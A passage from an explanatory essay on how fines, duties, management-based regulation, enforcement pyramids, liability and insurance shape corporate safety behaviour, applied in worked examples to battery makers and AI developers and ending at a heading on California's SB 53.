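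Gray and Scholz thought that fines also work by drawing attention. Managers can't attend to everything, and a fine may make safety a priority for a while. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found some support for this in Pennsylvania. Inspections with fines reduced both the injuries that OSHA's standards address and injuries unrelated to them, and the researchers concluded that some managers went beyond what the rules required. Managers who saw the fine as the price of a violation would have had no reason to do that.

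If this is right, fines strengthened the motive to prevent injuries. But a factory recovering from an unusually bad year would show the same pattern. Injuries of every kind, including those that no OSHA rule covers, would fall even without a fine.

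## What duties achieve, and how regulators combine them with penalties

When OSHA fines an employer for a serious hazard, it also orders the employer to fix it, so the factory studies can't show what the order would achieve alone. Laboratory experiments can test this, because experimenters can change what a rule requires without changing the financial incentives. People in these experiments often follow a duty even when they would earn more by ignoring it, at least for a while. Companies have a more mixed record, and most safety regulators back the duties they impose with some penalty.

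### Changing the duty but not the money

*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) reports a game that 108 students at the University of Siena played in groups of six. Each student received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to the group's pool. Each token contributed gave every member of the group 0.3 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.7 tokens and the other five gained 1.5 in total.

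The instructions required each student to contribute a minimum of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Students could still give less. Each had a one-in-twelve chance of an inspection, after which they lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for every token above it. A student's expected payoff was

20 − a + 0.3A + 0.1(a − â)

where a is the student's own contribution, A is the group's total and â is the required minimum. (The 0.1 is 1.2 divided by 12.) Whatever the minimum, contributing another token costs 1 and returns only 0.4. A student who cared only about money would therefore contribute nothing in any session.

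| Required minimum | Average contribution | What students expected others to give | Average planned contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

Requiring 16 tokens raised contributions by about 80 per cent, but requiring 4 made no statistically significant difference, probably because students already gave about twice that much when nothing was required.

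The higher minimum worked partly by changing what students expected of each other. Many people will contribute if they think others will, and a stated minimum helps them predict what others will give. The duty also seems to have increased students' own willingness to contribute, which is m in the model from the earlier sections. Galbiati and Vertova asked students how much they would give at each possible level of giving by the rest of their group. The averages of these plans, in the last column of the table, were higher when the minimum was higher, even for the same level of giving by others.

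The design did not hold everything constant. A student who gave 8 tokens could win a bonus when the minimum was 0 but risked a penalty when it was 16, and people tend to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Galbiati and Vertova also ran only one session for each minimum, so the three groups of students may have differed by chance.

Their later experiments answer the first of these doubts. *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) reports that a required minimum contribution had a sizeable effect even without penalties or rewards. Adding incentives too weak to make contributing profitable helped keep contributions high. The money reinforced the duty in these experiments, unlike in Haifa, where it seems to have undermined one.

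However, the effect of duties can fade. In the repeated games in Galbiati and Vertova's (2008) *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, contributions declined over time. The required minimum affected how fast they declined but did not stop the decline. An unexpected increase in the minimum temporarily raised contributions, while a decrease did not change the trend.

Whether people comply with a duty also depends on how they came to have it. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) reports an experiment in which severe sanctions deterred almost all free riding. Mild sanctions worked well only if participants had accepted the rule in a referendum, because voting for it led them to expect cooperation from each other. A company that helps to write its industry's safety rules might respond similarly, though it might also write weak ones.

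Presenting a fine as a price may sometimes help. *What Makes Law to Change Behavior?* compared two ways of presenting incentives too small to deter anyone. When the wording indicated what was good for the group, people cooperated more than they did without incentives, but only for a time. When the wording presented the incentive as a payment for neutral behaviour, the increase in cooperation lasted. Perhaps participants tired of a moral appeal that others ignored, whereas a price implied nothing about how others would behave.

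### A duty to write and follow a safety plan

A safety regulator often can't specify precautions in a duty because it doesn't know which ones each company needs. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, analyse one solution, making companies work out the precautions themselves. Under management-based regulation, a regulator of electric-bicycle batteries would require each company to study how its batteries might catch fire and write procedures to prevent this, rather than require a particular casing or set a maximum number of fires. It would usually also require the company to follow those procedures.

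Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where the regulator can't easily measure the result. Inspectors in American meat plants, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Since the late 1990s the plants have also had to identify the hazards at every stage of production and the points where they can control them. At each point the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks that it stays within the limit and records what it did whenever it didn't. California has since imposed a version of this duty on AI developers, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

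Companies know more about their own processes than inspectors do, and may accept a rule more readily if they wrote it. But they can also write a plan that costs them little. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of a company that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to itself. It would spend up to $100,000 on planning. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force it to adopt, the company would lose $100,000 on average, plus the cost of the planning itself, so it would prefer not to plan.

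Penalising a company for breaking its own plan can therefore lead to worse plans, because the company may promise very little if the regulator checks only whether it kept its promises. The regulator also has to judge whether the company searched seriously for hazards. If it checks only the search, companies may identify expensive precautions and never take them.

Regulators have found both kinds of checking difficult. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and it usually examined one product line, which was not running about half the time. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors still had plans that broke it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors permanently in meat plants, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01,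 it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of these had incomplete hazard analyses.

Food still seems to have become safer. Salmonella contamination fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. The planning rule may not explain all of this, because the department also set limits on Salmonella and tested for it. In the chemical industry, damage claims fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA adopted its accident-planning rule only in 1992, halfway through that period.

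Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, had a better basis for comparison, because fourteen American states made factories plan how to control toxic chemicals in the 1990s and others did not. Using data on just over 31,000 factories, she found that those with a duty to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The impact of pollution prevention* (2015) estimates that the average project to cut pollution at its source reduced releases of the chemicals it targeted by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year.

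Factories report these releases themselves, so there is some doubt about the result. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The states that adopted the rules may also have differed in other ways. Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without such a law also did better than the national average.

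The Massachusetts law required factories to plan but not to carry out the plans. That makes sense if using fewer chemicals also saves money, because a factory that discovers a saving will want to make it. A duty only to plan would achieve much less if a precaution only cost money, as the fire test does for the battery company.

Regulators must also decide how much detail to demand. Massachusetts asked for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives, which lets a company experiment but leaves an inspector little to check. The EPA's chemical-accident rule lists what the operating procedures must cover, down to start-up after an emergency shutdown. A longer list is easier to enforce, but with enough detail the regulator ends up writing the plan instead of the company.

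Approving safety plans in advance would catch weak ones before anyone relied on them, and Canada does this for fish processors. American regulators, who have less money for each site, review plans later. Private auditors can add capacity, but companies usually choose and pay them, so auditors have a reason not to be too strict.

### Promises that nobody enforced

Companies can also take on such duties when no law requires them to. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) treat legally required accident planning and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as two forms of the same approach.

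The American programme began in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted codes of environmental and safety management for its members. *Voluntary Codes* describes the Canadian version as both a statement of "moral obligations" and an elaborate management system. By the definition used here, both programmes set duties without fines.

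Jennifer Nash explains that trade associations impose such codes mainly in industries that the public sees as dangerous or untrustworthy. One company's disaster hurts the whole industry, so companies have a reason to act together, but each also has a reason to let the others pay for the improvement. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this free riding. He also warns of adverse selection, which here means that companies with poor records may be especially keen to join and share the programme's good name.

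King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members of a chemical industry association reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that the codes achieved much at the time. It doesn't prove that the programme made its members worse, because they may have had older plants or dirtier processes that were harder to improve. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

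The association replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later found similar features in successful programmes. He explains in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and that outsiders often check compliance.

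In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. They found that facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were less likely to do so.

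This could mean that direct threats crowd out commitment while general surveillance supports it, or that regulators threaten the facilities least likely to improve. Either way, the companies whose behaviour most needed to change were the least likely to keep a promise to police themselves.

*Building Better Compliance* reaches a similar judgement about voluntary programmes in general. Some have statistically significant effects, but these are often modest, and the research doesn't support using such programmes as a full substitute for law.

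### When coercion gets in the way

If duties fade without enforcement, but enforcement can weaken people's motives for complying, a regulator needs to know when it will do so. The legal scholar Yuval Feldman argues that this depends on the motive. Someone may recycle both to protect the environment and to impress the neighbours. Once the law penalises people who don't recycle, the neighbours can no longer tell who recycles on principle, but the evidence that recycling helps the environment stays the same.

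According to Feldman, sanctions are more likely to weaken solidarity or the wish to look good than to weaken a belief based on scientific evidence. They may even support people's respect for an authority they consider legitimate. He also distinguishes damage to a motive from damage to behaviour. A regulator may not need to worry if people follow a rule just as well with less enthusiasm, but it should worry if they now do only the minimum.

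Making the fire test mandatory should not easily crowd out the motivation of an engineer at the battery company who runs it because she has seen what happens to untested batteries. A colleague who runs it because he enjoys a reputation for being careful may lose interest once everyone has to run it. Feldman's distinctions are plausible but partly conjecture, and he stresses that the effect of any particular sanction is hard to predict.

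Companies also differ in how willing they are to comply. Chester Bowles, a former head of the US Office of Price Administration, estimated that 20 per cent of those subject to a regulation will comply automatically, 5 per cent will try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent will comply as long as they think the 5 per cent will get caught. *Building Better Compliance* notes that he based these numbers on experience, not research, and that they must vary between industries. But if he was even roughly right, a regulator that treats every company as a cheat will antagonise many that would have cooperated. If it trusts them all instead, it will lose the cooperation of the 75 per cent, who won't expect evaders to be caught.

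### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way round this in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher measures only if the company fails to cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid, because the regulator should use the mild ones at the bottom often and the severe ones at the top rarely.

Suppose an inspector finds that the battery company has skipped its fire test. She first explains the rule and asks the company to run the test. Managers who meant to comply have no reason to feel insulted, and the others don't yet know how far she will go. If the company still doesn't run the test, she sends a written warning, showing that she is willing to act without revealing what the penalty would be.

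The next step on the pyramid is a fine. In the day-care game, parents learn from a fine that the owner can do nothing worse, but here managers learn that the regulator has started to escalate and that prosecution comes next. A prosecution could end individual managers' careers, which the company can't easily compensate them for.

If the company still refuses to test, the regulator suspends its licence to sell batteries and, as a last resort, revokes it. At every step except revocation, the company still has further consequences to fear, which the earlier model called r. This works even if the company knows the possible penalties, as long as it can't assume that a payment will end the matter. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down the steps, so that improving is always worthwhile.

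In the battery example, escalating penalties deter violations only after the company has been caught once. Suppose the company launches a new model every year. With the original one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine, each untested launch still leaves it $4 million better off on average, so it never tests. Now suppose a second detected violation leads to a suspension costing $200 million. Once inspectors have caught the company, skipping another test has an expected cost of $40 million, so it tests every model from then on.

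But the company still gains by skipping tests until inspectors first catch it. On average, it will ship five untested models, including the one they catch. This may be tolerable if each violation does only a little harm. If a single untested battery could burn down a block of flats, the regulator should start further up the pyramid or inspect every launch.

The method also depends on the regulator returning to the same workplaces, but OSHA visits most workplaces so rarely that many employers would never meet the same inspector twice. And employers must believe that the regulator would use the harshest penalties, at the top of the pyramid. Officials may hesitate to close a large company because its staff and customers would suffer too.

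Penalties short of closure can help with this. *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018) describes how the Federal Reserve treated Wells Fargo after the bank had opened accounts without customers' permission and charged them wrongful fees. The bank paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines. It could keep serving customers, but it had to stop growing until it had reorganised its governance, risk management and compliance to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction, and it could not pay to have this limit removed.

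### Escalating penalties for air pollution

American air-pollution enforcement works somewhat like the pyramid. A factory with serious or repeated violations may become a "high priority violator" and face closer scrutiny and larger fines until it resolves the problem. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied this system in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020).

One study modelled how factories decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, using records of real factories' violations, investments and penalties. It found that most factories considered high-priority status a burden in itself, apart from the fines. The researchers then used the model to predict that pollution would do considerably more damage, for the same amount in fines, if penalties no longer depended on a factory's past.

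Escalation saves money because the regulator can be lenient with factories that fix their equipment after a first violation and keep heavy fines for those that don't. A flat fine high enough to make those factories comply would also apply to all the others.

This is good evidence that escalation can be efficient, but the change was simulated. The model also assumes that factories decide by weighing costs, so it provides no evidence on whether escalation protects moral motives better than a flat fine does. That part of the case for the pyramid is still supported mainly by argument.

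### Keeping a fine from becoming a price

Legislators can use several other features to make it harder for organisations to treat a fine as the cost of a permitted activity. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

| Feature | What it changes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalties for repetition | Paying once makes the next violation more expensive | A model estimated from pollution records |
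| Fines tied to gain or turnover | A large company can't violate cheaply | Arithmetic |
| No insurance or indemnity | Someone else can't absorb the penalty | A mathematical model |
| No tax deduction | The company bears the whole fine | Arithmetic |
| Published findings | Workers and customers may react | A study of real workplaces |
| Certification by an officer | A named person has to answer for the violation | Argument |
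| An order to fix the fault | Paying does not end the duty | Indirect evidence from factories |

Tying the fine to the company's gain solves a problem with flat fines, which deter only companies whose gain is below a certain amount. If inspectors catch one violator in five, a fine of more than five times the gain makes the violation unprofitable for every company. Disgorgement, which only takes back the gain, is not enough, because a company that saves $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of having to give it back still keeps $8 million on average.

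A regulator can look up a company's turnover but may not be able to measure its gain from a breach. Turnover can be a poor guide, though. If fines were based on it, a supermarket chain that sells a few batteries would pay an enormous fine for a trivial saving, and a start-up with no sales would pay nothing. Lund and Sarin found that repeat offenders paid smaller fines relative to their size, which is a reason to scale fines but does not show that scaled fines work better.

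Tax matters because companies compare costs after tax. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, skipping the $10 million fire test saves the battery company only $7.5 million, since it could have deducted the cost of the test. An expected fine of $6 million cancels most of that saving if the fine isn't deductible. If it is, the expected cost of the fine drops to $4.5 million. Deducting the fine also treats it as an ordinary business expense, like rent or electricity, which probably makes managers less likely to see it as a punishment.

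Insurance weakens penalties because it replaces an uncertain punishment with a regular premium. Fines on individual managers are also weaker if the company is allowed to pay them. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*, which summarises work by Admati and colleagues, limiting managers' indemnity and insurance would probably make enforcement more effective.

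Publicity has the best direct evidence, from the study that found OSHA's press releases improved compliance at other workplaces. It helps if the regulator publishes its own findings instead of relying on companies' reports about themselves. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research by Kim and Lyon, which found that voluntary reports of greenhouse-gas reductions to the US government were strategically biased and possibly no more than greenwash.

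Certification puts a manager's career at risk, and it also helps with proving intent. Prosecutors usually have to show that a manager intended to break the law, which is hard because, as Armour and colleagues point out, knowledge within a large company is scattered, sometimes deliberately. A manager who has signed will find it harder to claim that nobody told her, and she may ask more questions before signing. But she may just collect signatures from her subordinates, in which case the duty only adds paperwork.

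Armour and colleagues would put more pressure on directors. Executives paid in shares can sell them before a violation comes to light, so they have little reason to spend on compliance that pays off later. Investors can't correct this because companies disclose very little about their compliance work. Announcing a large compliance budget might even alarm investors by suggesting that the company had a lot of misconduct to prevent. Directors, who should supervise the executives, increasingly receive shares too.

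In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only if the failure is so complete that it amounts to bad faith. Armour and colleagues propose a stricter standard with a capped penalty. Directors who failed to oversee compliance would return part of their share-based pay, in proportion to shareholders' losses. The cap should stop directors from spending far too much on compliance out of fear. The proposal is based on a model of incentives, and it would not help where a violation had made shareholders richer.

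An order to fix the fault most clearly distinguishes a fine from a price. OSHA's fines come with such an order, but it is unknown how much of their effect on injuries comes from the order. Daily penalties can put pressure on a company that delays, if each day's penalty is more than the company saves by waiting.

### Discounts for reporting oneself

Many regulators reduce the fine if a company reports its own violation. Inspectors then learn about violations they would have missed, the harm may stop sooner, and a manager who discovers a problem has less reason to hide it.

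But the discount for self-reporting can make misconduct profitable, as can the discount for compliance programmes. In the model by Admati and colleagues, a company may break the rule more aggressively if it knows it can report itself later and pay less. They claim only that discounts can increase harm once companies plan for them.

In this example, the battery company again saves $10 million by skipping the test, but inspectors now catch half of all violators. With a fine of $30 million, the expected penalty is $15 million, so the company runs the test. The regulator then offers a 75 per cent discount for self-reporting. The company can now ship the untested battery, report itself before anyone investigates and pay $7.5 million. This leaves it $2.5 million better off than if it had run the test, so the fine no longer deters it.

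A smaller discount would avoid this, but it would attract fewer reports. The regulator would do better to take back the whole $10 million saving and waive the rest of the fine. A company that had missed the test by mistake would still rather report it and lose $10 million than wait and lose $15 million on average, while one that had skipped the test on purpose would gain nothing. The regulator would have to know how much the company had saved, and it should refuse the discount to a company that keeps reporting the same kind of violation.

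## Liability for harm, insurance and losses too large to pay

Unlike a fine, liability costs the battery company nothing until somebody suffers harm, and the money then goes to the victims, not the government. A fire that destroys a block of flats costs the company far more than one that scorches a garage, even if its managers made the same mistake in both cases.

Liability can work without anyone inspecting the company, but victims have to notice the harm, find out who caused it and sue. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, cites estimates in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that lawyers, courts and the litigants' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Courts also traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it probably caused the harm. If a factory's pollution causes 40 per cent of the cancers in a town and nobody can tell which ones, the factory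 may owe nothing.

### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability, which applies however careful a company was, and negligence, which applies only if it took too little care, lead to the same precautions in a simple model that Shavell sets out. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

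Under strict liability the company bears all of this, so it chooses the x that makes the total smallest. Call that amount x\*. Under a negligence rule where the courts require x\*, a company that spends x\* pays nothing more. If it spends less, it also pays for accidents, and its total cost is at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than x\*. So it spends x\* under this rule too.

The rules differ in who pays for the accidents that still happen. Suppose that even a properly tested battery has a 1 per cent chance of a defect that would do $300 million of damage, and a new model would earn the company $2 million after the cost of testing. The expected damage is $3 million, so launching the model does more harm than good. Under strict liability the company would drop it. Under negligence the company would test the model and launch it, because it would owe nothing for any fires. Negligence can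 therefore lead to too much of a dangerous activity even when everyone carries it out carefully.

Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they only have to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the company took, and they can't require precautions they can't observe, such as an engineer reading test results attentively. In practice, negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

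Under a negligence rule, an organisation pays only if it breached a duty of care, which is why Cooter classed negligence as a sanction and strict liability as a price. If payments weaken moral motives by making a choice look like a purchase, negligence should weaken them less than strict liability. This is only a guess, because the experiments on fines and decision frames did not compare the two rules.

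### Liability compared with safety rules

Governments can also require the precaution directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation if the company understands its product better than the regulator does, because the company can act on what it knows. It also tends to be cheaper to enforce. Shavell (2012) points out that regulators have to check companies whether or not they have hurt anyone, while courts look at a company's precautions only after an accident and can therefore examine them in more detail. But if the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, the prospect of damages won't make it careful, and a rule that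 applies before the accident works better.

Shavell thought actual law broadly follows this pattern, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. Pollution is a good example of such a hazard because it may come from several sources at once and cause slight harm to thousands of people years later.

His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator that can't tell which batteries are riskier might require 90 days of testing for all of them. A company that knows its cells are unusually unstable would still have a reason to test for 150 days, because it would have to pay for the damage from any fires. The 90-day rule would also bind a company too poor for the threat of damages to deter it.

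That argument depends on the company staying liable after it meets the standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that compliance should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce what it owes. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of unpredictable damages can discourage useful products. But with full protection, the company with the unstable cells would have no financial reason to go beyond 90 days.

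### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell shows that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat that harm as if it were only $30,000.

In an invented example, an AI developer worth $50 billion plans to release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, a twentieth as much. Even this figure may be too high, because much of a developer's market value reflects expected future profits, which would probably vanish after a catastrophe.

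Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and would halve the risk. On average, it would save society $500 million but the developer only $25 million, so a developer interested only in money wouldn't adopt it. The developer may also release a model that it should have kept back. If the release is worth $300 million to the developer, it would gain $250 million on average, while society as a whole would lose $700 million on average.

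A negligence rule helps a little, because a company that takes due care is not liable. Suppose the measure cost $40 million. Under strict liability the developer would still refuse, since the measure would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. Under negligence, if the courts treated the measure as due care, adopting it would remove the whole $50 million of expected liability, so the developer would go ahead. If the measure cost $200 million, the developer would refuse under either rule.

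Shavell considers several remedies. The law could make a parent company pay for its subsidiary, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. It could require companies to hold minimum assets, but this shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average. A chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 might have to close because its owner didn't have the required $2 million. Direct regulation can make companies take more care if the regulator knows what to require, but it doesn't make them pay for the remaining risk. Criminal penalties can deter managers who have nothing to fear from the company's bankruptcy, though prison is expensive for society.

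Companies also often pay less than they could, because officials fear bankrupting them. Atkinson (2023), in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, examined records of American businesses sentenced for federal crimes between 2002 and 2020. Judges reduced the fine for inability to pay in 54.2 per cent of cases where the company was in financial distress, and in 20.5 per cent of cases where it was solvent and operating. The data on criminal cases are incomplete, and nobody keeps equivalent records for civil penalties. But agencies that instruct officials to consider consequences such as bankruptcy impose at least 96 per cent of federal penalties by value.

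Atkinson doubts that many of the reductions were necessary. The memory-chip maker Hynix pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2005, and the fine range under the sentencing guidelines was $268 million to $537 million. Hynix paid $185 million over five years without interest, partly because it had cooperated and partly because officials thought a larger fine would endanger the company. It had made an operating profit of $310 million in the first quarter of that year. Atkinson's case studies are too few to show how often officials reduce fines unnecessarily.

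If officials reduce penalties for companies that look poor, a company has a reason to look poor, for example by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Atkinson found only one federal regulation, on vehicle safety, that lets officials consider whether a business has deliberately kept itself short of capital.

### Whether a breach feels less wrong when the contract sets a price

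When a company could cause far more harm than it can pay for, safety depends a lot on whether its managers feel obliged to prevent that harm. Research on contracts offers some evidence on whether attaching a payment to an obligation makes people feel less bound by it.

Someone who breaks a contract normally owes expectation damages, enough to leave the other side as well off as if the promise had been kept. Economists call a breach efficient if the person who breaks the contract still comes out ahead after paying these damages, and they predict that people will then breach. But in one of the studies in Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach*, 27.9 per cent of participants refused to break a contract even for the highest payout. *Breach Is For Suckers*, by Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, reports that people see breach as a moral harm, and as a worse one when the motive is gain than when it is avoiding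 a loss.

Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?*, found that people were more willing to break a contract for profit when it stated the damages they would owe (a liquidated-damages clause) than when the general law determined them. She suggests that the clause makes clear what each side expects of the other, so someone who pays the damages instead of performing the contract has not gone back on the deal.

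The result resembles the one in Haifa, where a fine seems to have made lateness more acceptable. But it isn't clear that the clause damaged anyone's morals, because the other side had agreed to the sum in advance and may have been content to receive it. People who live next to a battery warehouse have made no such agreement. Ordinary liability for accidents is also more like the general law of damages, under which people were more reluctant to break their promises. The finding is more relevant to a contract in which an AI developer promises a customer that it will test a model and names the sum it will owe if it doesn't.

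### Insurance that dulls care and insurance that demands it

Insurance can weaken liability just as it weakens fines. If the battery company pays a flat premium for full cover, the insurer spreads the cost of any fires over all its customers, and the managers have no financial reason to run the fire test.

The insurer, however, wants to avoid paying for fires. It can charge less to companies that run the test, or refuse to cover those that don't. According to Shavell, whether this works depends on how cheaply the insurer can check the precaution. It can easily confirm that a factory has installed a safety device, but it may not know how well a nuclear power station trains its operators.

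Companies that might cause more harm than they could pay for have little reason to buy insurance. If a person with $30,000 insured against $100,000 of harm, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses he would never have had to pay. The government can make insurance compulsory, but this can make those insured more or less careful.

Full cover at a fair price would cost the AI developer $1 billion, so it would release the model only if the release was worth at least that much. If the insurer could verify the $200 million safety measure, adopting it would cut the premium by $500 million, so the developer would do so. If the insurer couldn't verify it, the premium would stay the same and the developer would have no financial reason to take any care, whereas an uninsured developer would still have its own $50 billion at stake.

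The example also assumes that an insurer could pay out $1 trillion, which no private insurer could. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires the operators of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as the private market will sell them. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount per reactor. The act caps their total liability at the sum of these two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for losses above the cap.

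The shared fund gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. But the cap preserves the gap that Shavell described, because an operator pays no more for an accident that costs ten times the limit than for one that just reaches it. The government addresses that gap by licensing and inspecting reactors, so the industry's safety record can't show what the insurance scheme would have achieved on its own.

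### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to charge developers for this risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, these near misses are the only chance to make developers pay for the risk, because nobody could collect the damages after the catastrophe itself.

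In the example, the developer expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, which leaves $950 million uncovered. Suppose the fault that might cause the catastrophe also has a 1-in-20 chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage. If the court also awards $19 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected costs rise by $950 million. The developer can afford that award, and it now has good reason to spend $200 million on a measure that halves both risks.

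The calculation depends heavily on how common near misses are. If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the developer doesn't have. Weil accepts that his plan would not work very well if developers expect near misses to be rare. Some of the catastrophes people fear most might come without warning.

A developer could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A filter that halved the chance of the $100 million accident would save the developer about $475 million in expected punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees this is a potential problem. He would have courts give heavy weight to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Courts would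 then have to estimate both this relationship and the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert put that probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the damages would be $19 billion under the first estimate and $1.9 billion under the second.

Damages on that scale would also give a developer a strong reason to hide near misses. A regulator could counter this by requiring companies to report incidents, but it would then be relying on a duty to make liability work.

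Liability also wouldn't cover every way a developer can increase the danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil notes that one company's progress may push its rivals to move faster and take less care. He doesn't think it would be feasible or appropriate to make the first company pay for the harm its rivals then cause.

Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he argues that courts should apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the framework he presented at the center in February 2026 also requires insurance, with the minimum cover rising with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. This would give insurers a reason to examine the models, though the earlier example shows that the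 effect on safety depends heavily on whether insurers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Insurers have begun to respond to AI in both ways that Shavell's analysis suggests. In 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering insurance for AI agents together with a safety standard and audits. Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

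Legislators have not settled on one approach either. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI company was at fault. The European Union is still extending strict product liability to software, including AI, under a separate directive that member states must apply from December 2026. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people harmed by AI systems sue the developers under federal product-liability law.

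## Laws that penalise AI developers for breaking safety commitments

Legislators have made more progress with fines for AI developers than with liability, and they started from the safety frameworks that the largest developers were already publishing. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It usually names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, explains how the developer will test for them, and commits the developer to certain safeguards if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar frameworks.

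AI developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. A developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but no AI safety statute required it to have one. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws covering these frameworks, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law requires large developers to have a framework and penalises those that don't follow it. This is management-based regulation, like the requirement for meat plants to have hazard plans.

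### What California's SB 53 requires

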